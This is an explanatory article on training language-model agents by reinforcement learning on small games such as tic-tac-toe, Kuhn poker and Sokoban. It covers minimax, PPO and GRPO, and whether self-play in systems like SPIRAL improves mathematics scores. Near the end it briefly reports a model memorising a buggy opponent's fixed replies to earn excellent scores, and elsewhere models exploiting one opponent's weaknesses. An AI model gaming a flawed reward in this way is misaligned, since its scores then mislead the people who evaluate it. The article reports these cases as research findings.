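# Reinforcement learning of language-model agents on small perfect-information games, and what it shows about general agents

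## Small board games and how a language model is trained to play them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and an update rule makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable. Researchers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots, this way, and some use small games and puzzles such as tic-tac-toe, Nim, Connect Four and Sokoban. These games are useful for studying the model, even though ordinary programs can already compute the best moves in most of them exactly. A model that has become good at tic-tac-toe may have learned to reason more carefully in general, or only to play tic-tac-toe. Researchers disagree about which usually happens and what evidence would settle the question.

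The disagreement depends on a few definitions from game theory and on training details. A three-by-three board is small enough to work through both by hand.

### Games with exact answers

A game has perfect information if every player sees the whole state of play, as in chess and tic-tac-toe. Poker lacks perfect information because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives the usual scores of +1 for the winner and -1 for the loser, which sum to zero. A draw gives both players 0.

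The game tree of such a game starts at the opening position, has a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every reply, and so on down to the finished games. For tic-tac-toe, *Alpha-Beta Pruning via Monadic Continuations* (2026), a paper on programming search algorithms, counts 9! = 362,880 orders in which the nine squares can fill up. (Some of these orders run on past a win, so there are fewer real games than that.)

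The minimax value of a position is the result it leads to if both sides play perfectly from there. One computes it backwards. Finished games have known scores. One move earlier, the player to move picks the best score on offer, and the calculation climbs the tree in this way until it reaches the position of interest. With all scores written from X's side, and $s_a$ for the position after move $a$, the rule is

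$$V(s) = \max_a V(s_a) \text{ if X moves}, \qquad V(s) = \min_a V(s_a) \text{ if O moves}.$$

Number the squares 1 to 9, row by row. X holds 1 and 3, O holds 2 and 5, and X is to move:

```
X O X
4 O 6
7 8 9
```

O threatens to complete the middle column at 8. X cannot win on this move because O's mark on 2 blocks the top row. If X plays 4, 6, 7 or 9, O takes 8 and wins, so each of those moves has the value -1.

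The remaining move is 8. After it, O can complete only the middle row, which needs both 4 and 6, and X can always take one of them. X has three open lines (1-4-7, 3-6-9 and 7-8-9), but it is O's turn. If O takes 7, only 3-6-9 stays open, and O can block that too. If O takes 4, it threatens to win at 6. X must take 6, which creates a threat at 9. O then blocks at 9, and the board fills up without a winner. The replies at 9 and 6 are mirror images of these. Every reply leads to a draw, so square 8 is worth 0, and the position is worth the largest of 0, -1, -1, -1 and -1, which is 0.

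A search program can skip part of this work. Once it has found that O wins at 8 after X plays 4, it can ignore O's other replies, because no result is worse for X than a loss. Alpha-beta pruning applies this shortcut throughout the tree. In *Alpha-Beta Pruning via Monadic Continuations*, it cuts the 362,880 plays to 9,335 and returns the same answer, a draw.

A game is solved when someone has computed its outcome under best play. Tic-tac-toe is a draw, and Connect Four is a win for the player who moves first. Checkers took far more work. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that it is a draw, after months of computation. For chess, which has about 10<sup>47</sup> positions by the estimate Plaat gives, programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach.

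### The usual environments

In reinforcement learning, an environment is the program that stores the state and applies the rules. The environments that appear repeatedly in work on language models range from very small to very large, and some do not fit the definitions above.

| Environment | Players | Task | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | Three in a row on a 3×3 board | Full; solved, a draw |
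| Nim | 2 | Take objects from heaps; the last object wins | Full; a formula gives the winner |
| Connect Four | 2 | Drop discs into columns; four in a row wins | Full; solved, first player wins |
| Chess | 2 | Checkmate | Full, but unsolved |
| Sokoban | 1 | Push boxes onto marked squares | All visible, no opponent |
| FrozenLake | 1 | Cross a grid without falling into a hole | All visible; moves can be random |
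| Kuhn poker | 2 | Bet on a single card from a deck of three | Zero-sum, but cards are hidden |

Nim can be solved exactly with simple arithmetic. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and adds them column by column without carrying. The player to move loses against best play if every column comes to zero, as with heaps of 1, 2 and 3, and can win otherwise.

One-player games, which Plaat says people usually call puzzles, have no opponent and so no minimising step. This leaves a classical planning problem, which *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and game tests for language models, defines as having a known starting state, a set of goal states, a set of actions, and a rule that fixes the next state for each action. A solution is a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state. Sokoban fits this definition exactly. The player can push a box but not pull it,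 so a box in the wrong corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

FrozenLake fits this category only with its slippery ice switched off. In the standard slippery version, the player moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and slides to one side or the other the rest of the time. The player can still see the whole board, but no fixed list of moves is sure to reach the goal, so the player can only maximise the chance of reaching it. Backgammon is similarly hard to classify because of its dice, though Plaat notes that some writers count it as a perfect-information game.

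Kuhn poker is a bigger departure because each player sees only one card and must guess the other player's. Good play includes bluffing at random with a certain frequency, so what a player can see doesn't determine a single best move.

Researchers train models on hidden-information games alongside tic-tac-toe partly for convenience, since the same software can run both and both end in a win or a loss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also wanted variety for *SPIRAL*, a system that trains language models by self-play. They used tic-tac-toe to train spatial reasoning, Kuhn poker for reasoning about probability, and a simple negotiation game for what they call strategic optimisation. When a game has hidden information, they add the past actions to the text that the model reads. Yao and colleagues use a wider mix of games. Their tests progress from tic-tac-toe through Connect Four to chess, then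 to the cooperative card game Hanabi and to Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. Mixing games makes it harder to isolate the effect of perfect-information games. If a model improves after training on three games together, one cannot credit tic-tac-toe with the improvement unless somebody has also trained a model on tic-tac-toe alone, as Liu and colleagues did for one of their models.

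### One turn of a language-model agent

A language-model agent reads a state as text, writes some reasoning, chooses an action, and repeats. The prompts are simple. For example, *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) prints one for a tic-tac-toe variant on a five-by-five board, where a player wins by forming a square with four marks. The prompt contains the rules, the side the model plays, the board as five rows of text, a letter for every cell, and a list of the legal actions. It ends with an instruction to give exactly one action, in a fixed format, after any reasoning.

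Applied to the blocking position, such a prompt would give the three rows of the board, state that the model plays X, and list 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 as legal. The model might write that O holds 2 and 5 and needs 8, so X has to take 8, and then give 8 as its action. A short program finds the action in the text by pattern matching, checks that the square is free, and marks it. The opponent replies, perhaps at 4, and the model receives a new board:

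```
X O X
O O 6
7 X 9
```

Now O threatens 6, and the cycle starts again.

In this literature, a turn is one response, containing the model's reasoning and its move. It can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Liu and colleagues allow up to 8,192 tokens in a response. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained Google's small Gemma 2 model on tic-tac-toe and some simpler choice problems, with a default limit of 256 tokens. The environment uses only the move and nobody checks the reasoning, so a model can describe the board wrongly, play the right square and still receive the full reward.

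The way a study handles illegal moves affects its scores a good deal. When Schmied and colleagues find no valid action in a response, they play a random one and subtract 5 from the reward. Yao and colleagues let the model try again up to ten times before it loses. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), a study of what tic-tac-toe training changes inside small models, scores an illegal or unreadable move as an immediate forfeit. Its untrained model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, forfeited 121 of its 160 games, while the trained one forfeited none of 154. Much of what training adds in a case like this is the ability to name a free square in the right format, which is useful but well short of strategy. Schmied and colleagues also found that their model needed a list of legal moves in the prompt to play well. Win rates from papers that differ on these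 points are not comparable.

The opponent can be a fixed program or, in self-play, the model itself. Liu and colleagues use one set of parameters for both sides and change only the part of the prompt that names the side, so the model soon has to play as O against whatever it has learned as X.

### From results to updates

The model is itself the policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$ to board $s$. After a game with return $R$ (+1, 0 or -1), the simplest policy-gradient method moves the parameters in the direction

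$$\hat g = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\,(R - b),$$

where the sum runs over the model's turns. The gradient term is the change to the parameters that would make response $y_t$ more likely. The factor $R - b$ is the advantage: it sets how far to go, and in which direction. If the game went better than the baseline $b$, every response in it becomes more probable, and if it went worse, every response becomes less probable.

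The baseline is an estimate of the expected return. Subtracting it reduces the noise in the updates. Their average direction stays the same because a policy's probabilities always add up to one, which makes the average of the gradient term zero. Tic-tac-toe favours the side that moves first, so in self-play a win by X is weaker evidence of good play than a win by O. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average for each game and each side, giving each new result a weight of 5 percent. If X has lately averaged +0.3 and O -0.3, a draw counts as -0.3 for X and +0.3 for O.

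This formula gives every response in a game the same credit, whether the move was good or a blunder. Finding better ways to divide the credit has become a research subject of its own.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, adds two things. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it at OpenAI for simulated robots and video games. Its first addition is a limit on the size of the update. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $A$ the advantage. PPO maximises

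$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more likely stops increasing the objective once the action is 20 percent more likely than before, which discourages larger changes based on a single batch of data. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and -0.39 without it.

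The other addition is the critic, a network that learns to predict the return from each state. With a critic, the advantage of a move is roughly the reward it brings plus the critic's value for the next state, minus its value for the state before. If, in the earlier blocking position, the model takes square 8 half the time and then draws, and the opponent wins after any other move, a well-trained critic values the position at -0.5. Taking 8 leads to a position worth 0, so that move gets an advantage of +0.5, while taking 4 leads to a position worth -1 and gets an advantage of -0.5. The critic's value of -0.5 for the blocking position differs from the minimax value of 0 because the critic predicts how the current model will do against the current opponent, whereas minimax assumes perfect play.

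Critics are expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models to solve mathematics problems, notes that the critic is typically about as large as the model it assists. The reward usually arrives only with the last token of a response, which also makes it hard to learn an accurate value for all the tokens before it. Schmied and colleagues economise by attaching a small value-predicting layer to the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* drops the critic altogether. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

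$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model samples four responses to the blocking position, where square 8 earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. If one response is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of -0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the board contributes nothing to the update. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on replacing the clipping rule, mentions the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in such cases. It also warns that the result depends on the formula used for the standard deviation. The version that divides by three instead of four gives advantages of +1.5 and -0.5 in this example.

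The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all responses get the same reward. In a group of 64 responses, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a single success has an advantage of almost 8, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. Training therefore strongly reinforces both rare good moves on hard boards and lucky guesses.

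GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and gives every token in a response the same advantage. The original version also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long failed response is penalised less per token than a short one. *OR Else* describes a corrected variant, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out this division because its developers, Liu and colleagues, found that the original objective can favour longer and longer responses.

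GRPO was developed for mathematics problems, where a prompt is one question and a response is one answer. This format suits games less well, because two games that begin on the same empty board reach different positions after a move or two. Researchers must therefore decide whether a group consists of several responses to one position or several whole games from the same start.

### Reward for the result, or for the solver's move

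All these methods start from a numerical reward. Liu and colleagues, like Schmied and colleagues, have the model play a game and reward it for the result. Nagar and Tan instead list every reachable tic-tac-toe position and compute the best moves by minimax. They then show the model one board at a time and reward it for naming a best move, so it never plays a game during training. They also give separate rewards for legality and correct format, with equal weight.

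At the blocking position, the solver immediately labels 8 as right and every other move as wrong, regardless of the opponent. The result of a game is much noisier. If X takes 4 instead against an opponent that moves at random, the opponent plays the winning reply at 8 one time in four. Half the time it plays 6 or 9, and X wins by completing the left column at 7. In the remaining quarter it blocks at 7, and X can still draw. The blunder therefore has an average return of +1/4, while blocking at 8 averages +1/2 against the same opponent. Blocking is still better, but only by a quarter of a point, compared with a whole point against a perfect player, and the blunder will look better in many individual games.

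A model trained on results therefore learns to beat the opponents it meets. Schmied and colleagues trained against a random player, Monte Carlo tree search (a program that judges moves by sampling many continuations), and a version of that program that plays half its moves at random. Against the random player, the model's average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against full tree search, it rose from -0.95 to 0, so a model that had lost nearly every game now broke even with an opponent the researchers treat as optimal. I think the second figure is better evidence of sound play, because a model can't break even with a strong opponent by relying on it to overlook threats.

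Solver labels have their own drawbacks. They are available only for games small enough to run the solver on, which rules out chess and anything larger. They also depend on small scoring choices. Nagar and Tan score a win as 10 minus the number of moves it takes, so a slower forced win counts as a mistake even though it has the same minimax value as a quick one. Finally, the model has to reproduce only the result of the solver's search, and it may find a way to do so that takes less computation than searching.

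### What a language model brings to an old method

Game-playing programs learned from their own games long before language models existed. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon started with random weights in 1992 and improved by playing itself. Plaat recounts that it reached an intermediate human level with only the raw board as input, and a world-class level once Tesauro added a simple search. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined deep neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules by self-play.

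Those programs began with no knowledge, and their networks could only judge positions and suggest moves. A pretrained language model begins with language, some knowledge of the rules from its training text, and habits of reasoning such as going through cases one by one. Its knowledge of the rules can be incomplete. Before further training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model of Nagar and Tan named a legal move on only 11.7 percent of boards; after training on legal moves alone, its best version did so on all of them. A language model also lacks the search program that ran alongside AlphaZero's network, so any looking ahead has to happen in the text it writes or in the computation behind each token.

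The larger difference is that a language model uses the same parameters to choose a square in tic-tac-toe and to answer questions about algebra. An update that improves its play can therefore make it better or worse at other tasks, and researchers can measure the effect. They could not do this with TD-Gammon, which could only play backgammon. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematical text before it plays any games. If it scores higher on a mathematics test afterward, the games may have taught it something new or only made it more likely to use what it had already learned.

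## The case that self-play on small games teaches general reasoning

Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach something new, and that a model which learns to win them also gets better at mathematics. They start from the shortage of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, which people have to write with answers that a program can check. A game needs only its rules, because the program that runs it determines who won, and the model can play as many games as the hardware allows.

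A fixed set of problems also gets easier as the model improves, until there is little left to learn from it. In self-play the opponent is the model itself, so each improvement makes the next game harder. Liu and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum.

Winning also takes habits that are useful elsewhere, such as going through the opponent's possible replies and weighing a risky move against a safe one. Liu and colleagues think small games are a good place to learn these habits because there is little else to learn in them, and because memorised tricks stop working once the opponent changes. (This is easier to accept for poker than for tic-tac-toe, where a player could memorise a safe reply to every position.)

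### One model in two seats

In SPIRAL, one model plays both seats of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources they value differently. It receives a reward only at the end of each game. The main experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter Alibaba model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Training runs for 400 steps of 128 turns each, for a total of 51,200 turns, or several thousand games. One run takes about 25 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

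The first and second players rarely have equal chances of winning, and the advantage shifts during training. At the start, games lasted 1.69 moves on average and the second player won 57.3 percent of them, probably because an illegal move loses and the first player has the first chance to make one. By step 400, games lasted 9.55 moves on average and the first player won 62.4 percent.

Let $\mu$ be the first seat's average return in some game. The second seat's average is then $-\mu$, and *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the average over both seats is always zero. A single baseline for both seats would therefore stay near zero and subtract almost nothing. Responses would have an average advantage of $\mu$ from the first seat and $-\mu$ from the second, even when the play was ordinary.

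Liu and colleagues avoid this with their separate running averages, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation, or RAE. For each game $G$ and seat $p$, it computes

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the last 14 games carry about half of the average's weight, so the average can track a player who keeps changing. The baseline already includes the new result when it is subtracted, so the advantage equals $\alpha(R_p - b)$, where $b$ is the old baseline. The only effect is to make the updates 5 percent smaller.

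If we pool the three games and use the win rates at step 400, the baselines are about +0.25 for the first seat and -0.25 for the second. A win then has an advantage of +0.75 from the first seat and +1.25 from the second, and a loss has -1.25 from the first and -0.75 from the second. Subtracting the baselines lowers the average squared advantage only from 1 to 0.94, although the reduction could be larger in a single lopsided game.

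Given such a small saving, the effect of leaving RAE out is surprising. At around step 150 the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent. After step 200 the gradients were close to zero, so it could not recover. Liu and colleagues call this thinking collapse. (Training can also collapse in single-player puzzles, which have no seats.)

A second system suggests that separate baselines help but that training can avoid collapse without them. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. They scored play on a scale from 0, the worst they observed, to 100, the theoretical best. When they merged the two seats' averages, their tic-tac-toe model improved from 75.3 to 82.7 as first player and fell from 32.1 to 31.2 as second. It got worse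 in both seats at Connect Four, which it had not trained on. In Hanabi, where both players receive the same reward, merging the averages made little difference to the model trained on that game. None of these models collapsed. Yuan and colleagues started from a model that could already reason at length and penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour, so the collapse in SPIRAL may have required more than a missing baseline.

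### Gains outside the games

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks. Six contain mathematics problems, many of them from competitions. The other two are GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitation of 25,000 winning games | 39.7 |
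| Self-play, negotiation only | 40.0 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe only | 41.3 |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 41.3 |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5 |
| Kuhn poker against Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |

The 10.5-point gain from training on all three games held up when Liu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, which gave a score of 44.5 ± 0.5. Training the model to imitate games played by Qwen3-32B, a model eight times as large, produced a smaller gain, and doubling the number of games to about 52,000 didn't increase it. Exposure to good play therefore doesn't explain the whole gain.

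Liu and colleagues also describe the three games as complementary, which the results support only in part. Training on all three gives the best score, but training on tic-tac-toe and poker gives a score two points lower than training on poker alone.

Other models gained very different amounts from the same three games. Qwen3-8B-Base rose by 10.1 points and Octothinker-8B, another base model, by 8.0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, rose by 2.0, from 23.9 to 25.9. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason on a stronger model's outputs, rose by 1.4, from 60.4 to 61.8. The models with more prior training gained less, which we would expect if part of the improvement came from something other than the games, such as learning to answer in the required format.

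Improving a model already trained on mathematics is a harder test of self-play. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model by reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems, and it scored 46.0, higher than with games alone. Self-play afterward raised the score to 48.1, while training on games first and mathematics second gave 46.5. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on more mathematics for the same number of extra steps, so some of the two-point gain may come from longer training. Still, self-play did not lower the mathematics-trained model's score, whereas supervised training on game transcripts lowered DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B's by two points.

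### An opponent at the right level

The argument from an automatic curriculum has a simple mathematical core. Suppose a model wins a fraction $p$ of its games and never draws. Its baseline settles at $2p-1$, so a win has an advantage of $2(1-p)$ and a loss has $-2p$. The average squared advantage is

$$p\cdot 4(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\cdot 4p^2 = 4p(1-p).$$

This value is 1 when the model wins half its games and 0 when it wins or loses all of them. It is 0.19 against an opponent that the model beats one time in twenty. Self-play keeps $p$ at one half, averaged over the two seats, however strong the model becomes.

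Liu and colleagues compared training by self-play on Kuhn poker with training against three fixed opponents. Training failed completely against the opponent that played random legal moves. That opponent never broke the rules, so the model could win only by giving a legal, correctly formatted answer on every turn. If the model does this on 30 percent of turns, it gets through three turns in only 2.7 percent of games. In self-play, one copy wins when the other makes an illegal move, so there are rewards from the first game.

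The two language-model opponents occasionally made illegal moves, so the model could begin to learn. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, it won no games at step 16, 37.5 percent at step 128 and 62.5 percent at step 384, but its benchmark average ended slightly below the untrained model's. Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses. It also lost every game during many early steps, so it got less useful practice than the self-play model.

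The paper reports that the model won between 51 and 52 percent of games against its own version from 16 training steps earlier, as evidence that self-play keeps the challenge constant. But a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games. The model's win rate against an outside opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash, rose from 12.5 to 67.4 percent during training on all three games, which is better evidence that it improved.

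Yuan and colleagues found the same trade-off with a perfect-information game. They trained one model on tic-tac-toe by self-play and another against a fixed tree-search program. The model trained against the program became better at tic-tac-toe, scoring 88.0 as first player and 42.0 as second, compared with 75.3 and 32.1 for the self-play model. But self-play training carried over better to Connect Four, a larger game, where the self-play model scored 30.7 and 14.9 and the other scored 20.4 and 5.7.

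Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) tested more levels of opponent in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. They had Qwen2-7B-Instruct play six games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim, against a random player, itself, and tree-search programs of increasing strength. They labelled each move good or bad by how often it had led to a win, then trained the model to prefer the good ones. Self-play gave the most even mix of good and bad moves and the largest improvement in play. Duplicating examples from games against the weakest tree-search program to match the number from self-play made the results worse, so the number of examples does not explain self-play's advantage. Even matches don't fully explain it either, because the untrained model won 57 percent of its games against the random player, almost as even a contest as self-play, and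 still learned less from them. Zhang and colleagues measured only game play, so their results support the curriculum argument but don't show any effect on mathematics.

In tic-tac-toe, the curriculum also ends once both players stop making mistakes. Every game is then a draw, so every return equals the baseline of zero and provides no learning signal.

### From one game to another

If self-play teaches general habits, they should appear first in games similar to the ones the model trained on. Liu and colleagues enlarged the boards and decks. On five-by-five tic-tac-toe, their self-play model won 27.3 percent of its games, compared with 5.5 percent for the untrained model and 17.8 percent for a model trained to imitate Qwen3-32B. On the ordinary board, the self-play and imitation models were closer, winning 54.3 and 46.9 percent of their games.

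Liu and colleagues also took models that had each been trained on a single game and had them play each other at unfamiliar games. The tic-tac-toe specialist won 56.0 percent of its games at Snake, where players steer around a grid. The negotiation specialist won 55.8 percent at a game of lying and questioning. The poker specialist won 91.7 percent at Pig Dice, in which a player keeps rolling for points but loses the turn's points after rolling a one. The researchers interpreted these results as evidence that each game develops the skill they chose it for.

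The first two margins are small, and all of them depend on the other players. At Pig Dice the negotiation specialist won only 1.1 percent, which raised the other players' scores. Even so, if each pair played equally often, the poker specialist must have beaten the tic-tac-toe specialist in about five games out of six, a large lead in a game with no cards.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the habits of reasoning in 290 of the model's poker games and 46,792 of its solutions to mathematics problems. One habit was calculating expected values. For example, a player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet can work out that calling loses two chips and folding loses one. During training, the share of games with this kind of calculation rose from 15 to 78 percent, and the share of mathematics solutions rose from 12 to 28 percent. Another habit, working case by case, appeared in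 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. Liu and colleagues call this near-perfect transfer, but similar frequencies don't show that the model learned the habit in games and then applied it to mathematics.

The frequencies also don't measure whether the reasoning is right. To illustrate case analysis in mathematics, Liu and colleagues print a solution to

$$m^2 + 2\cdot 3^n = m\,(2^{n+1}-1).$$

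The model tries $n$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3, finds $m$ = 6 and $m$ = 9 at $n$ = 3, and dismisses every larger $n$ because exponentials grow quickly. But $n$ = 5 also works, with $m$ = 9 or $m$ = 54. For $m$ = 9, both sides equal 567. The model had learned the form of a case analysis but didn't complete one, and the classifier would still count it as case analysis.

### Rewarding more than the result

Later systems keep self-play but change how they assign rewards. For each turn, Yuan and colleagues add up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtract the average for that player's seat. This helps most in Hanabi, where each successfully played card earns both players a point, so a turn gets credit only for points scored from then on. In tic-tac-toe, the result comes on the last turn, so every turn gets the same credit for it. Credit differs between turns only because of small extra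 rewards for a valid format and a short response.

Yuan and colleagues then placed the model trained on all three games in two systems where several copies of a model solve problems together. In a debate system, where copies argue against each other, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 76.0. In AutoGen, where they cooperate, it rose from 79.1 to 82.2. Yuan and colleagues argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games for teamwork. One of their results fits this poorly, because the specialist in poker, a competitive game, and the specialist in Hanabi, a cooperative one, both averaged 81.5 in AutoGen.

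Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, address a weakness in SPIRAL's reward. A win reinforces whatever reasoning came before it, including rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen" that are useless outside the game. They keep SPIRAL's games and its advantage, $A_{\text{game}}$, but have GPT-4 read the reasoning and adjust the advantage to

$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi + \beta\,\psi, \qquad \beta = 0.2.$$

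The coefficient $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well the reasoning would apply outside the game. GPT-4 scores the reasoning on its abstract concepts (weighted 0.35), its clear and reusable structure (0.35) and its appeals to general principles (0.30). As a suggested test, GPT-4 can replace the game's terms with letters and check whether the logic still holds. The second score, $\psi$, runs from -1 to 1 and depends on whether the reasoning deepens during the game, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions.

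If a win from the second seat has an advantage of 1.25, the best scores on both measures raise it to 1.45. The worst scores lower it to -0.2, so training discourages what the model did in a game it won. Oddly, the multiplier $\varphi$ removes the penalty for a loss after crude reasoning but keeps the full penalty for a loss after abstract reasoning. So $\varphi$ makes the model learn mainly from the games in which it reasoned abstractly, rather than rewarding abstraction itself. Only $\psi$ directly encourages a way of reasoning.

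On the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, Feng and colleagues' scores average 33.1 for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, 37.5 for their own run of SPIRAL, 43.3 for STRATAGEM, and 40.8 for STRATAGEM without $\psi$. STRATAGEM leads their run of SPIRAL by 5.8 points, but it is 1.2 points below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues report for the original. Some of the more striking gains also depend on a few questions. The test set from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so the rise from 10 to 20 percent means three more problems solved.

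STRATAGEM also gives up part of the original argument, because its rewards no longer come from the rules alone. GPT-4's marking costs only about $100 per run, but it brings an outside model's idea of good reasoning into the training. Five human annotators, who did not know which model had written what, rated STRATAGEM's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's, by 4.06 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. The reward therefore changed the writing as intended, but it is harder to tell whether more abstract writing caused the better mathematics.

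### Tic-tac-toe on its own

Tic-tac-toe is the only perfect-information game that any of the three systems used in training. Each study also trained a model on it alone. The averages cover eight benchmarks for SPIRAL and STRATAGEM and seven for MARSHAL, here with a single model answering on its own:

| Study | Untrained | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | All three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 34.0 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 44.5 |
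| Yuan and colleagues | 60.7 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
| Feng and colleagues | 33.1 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 |

In SPIRAL, tic-tac-toe alone produced about 70 percent of the full gain. The improvement was 13.2 points on Minerva Math and 10.5 on MMLU-Pro, but only 2.2 on MATH500 and 0.4 on the 2024 AIME. The trained model's scores on three competition sets correspond to whole numbers of questions, which is consistent with a single attempt at each, while the untrained model's scores are averages over many attempts, so the comparison may mix two ways of scoring. Excluding those three sets does not shrink the average gain, which is 7.6 points on the other five.

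Yuan and colleagues started from a model that already reasoned well, and training it on tic-tac-toe added only 2.8 points. Four extra correct answers account for more than half of that gain, three on a set of 40 competition problems and one on a set of 30. Tic-tac-toe did better than poker and better than all three games together, whereas in the other two studies poker did better than tic-tac-toe. Feng and colleagues tested programming, which SPIRAL's benchmarks did not cover. Their tic-tac-toe model scored 78.5 percent, compared with 67.9 for the model before training on games and 77.9 for the one trained on all three games.

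## The case for small games as test benches for training methods

Other researchers train models on the same games to test the training method, without expecting the models to improve at mathematics or other work. Small games let them find where a method fails using little compute, and exact answers let them measure how badly it fails. Training a model that learns only to push boxes in Sokoban is still useful if it exposes a fault that would also spoil a larger, more expensive run.

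### What a game supplies

In a solved game, researchers can compute the best moves in any position and count a model's mistakes directly. They can also restore any position and have the model try it again many times. Episodes are short, so the move that went wrong is usually easy to find. *TSR* (2026), a paper on choosing better episodes to train on, gives an example from Sokoban. The agent pushes the box right because that is a legal move, the box gets stuck, and the agent moves in circles until the episode ends. A program that tries all four directions and keeps the best attempt avoids this mistake.

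Small games take little compute, which matters most when repeating experiments. Two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results. One of the SPIRAL runs took about 200 processor-hours. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used about 92,800 processor-hours to develop agents that fix faults in software, and trained with a single seed because repeating the runs was infeasible at that scale.

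### Tic-tac-toe on two processors

Fiorucci (2026), in *Let LLMs Wander*, a talk for software engineers, described a much smaller project that aimed to turn LFM2, a small open model from Liquid AI, into a strong tic-tac-toe player. At first the model struggled to follow the format or name a free square. Fiorucci had GPT-5 mini play 200 games, removed the ones it lost, and trained LFM2 on the rest for a few minutes. The next stage was reinforcement learning, with one graphics processor generating games and another updating the model.

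The opponent used minimax but played a random move with a probability that Fiorucci could set, at first between 20 and 70 percent. The update rule was a variant of GRPO, so any difference in reward within a group of games should come from the model's play. Fiorucci therefore gave every game in a group an equally strong opponent that always answered the same board with the same move. Each batch also contained an even mix of strong and weak opponents. Training was still unstable and sometimes collapsed with batches of fewer than 256 games, which Fiorucci attributes to the model learning from too few games and opponents at once.

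After the first long run, the model drew 85 percent of its games against a perfect opponent. Fiorucci read the games and found that the model sometimes let its opponent set up two winning lines at once. A second run, with stronger opponents and more random sampling of the model's text, made it better than GPT-5 mini against perfect play. Training against perfect opponents alone had failed because the model then played too defensively to exploit a random player's errors.

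One fault was in the game program, where an earlier version of the opponent always chose the first free square when several moves were equally good. The model memorised the opponent's replies and got excellent scores, and Fiorucci became suspicious only after playing against the model. A fault like this is easy to miss in any environment, but in tic-tac-toe one person could find it by playing a few games. The figure of 256 is less certain, since it comes from one person's experiments with one model.

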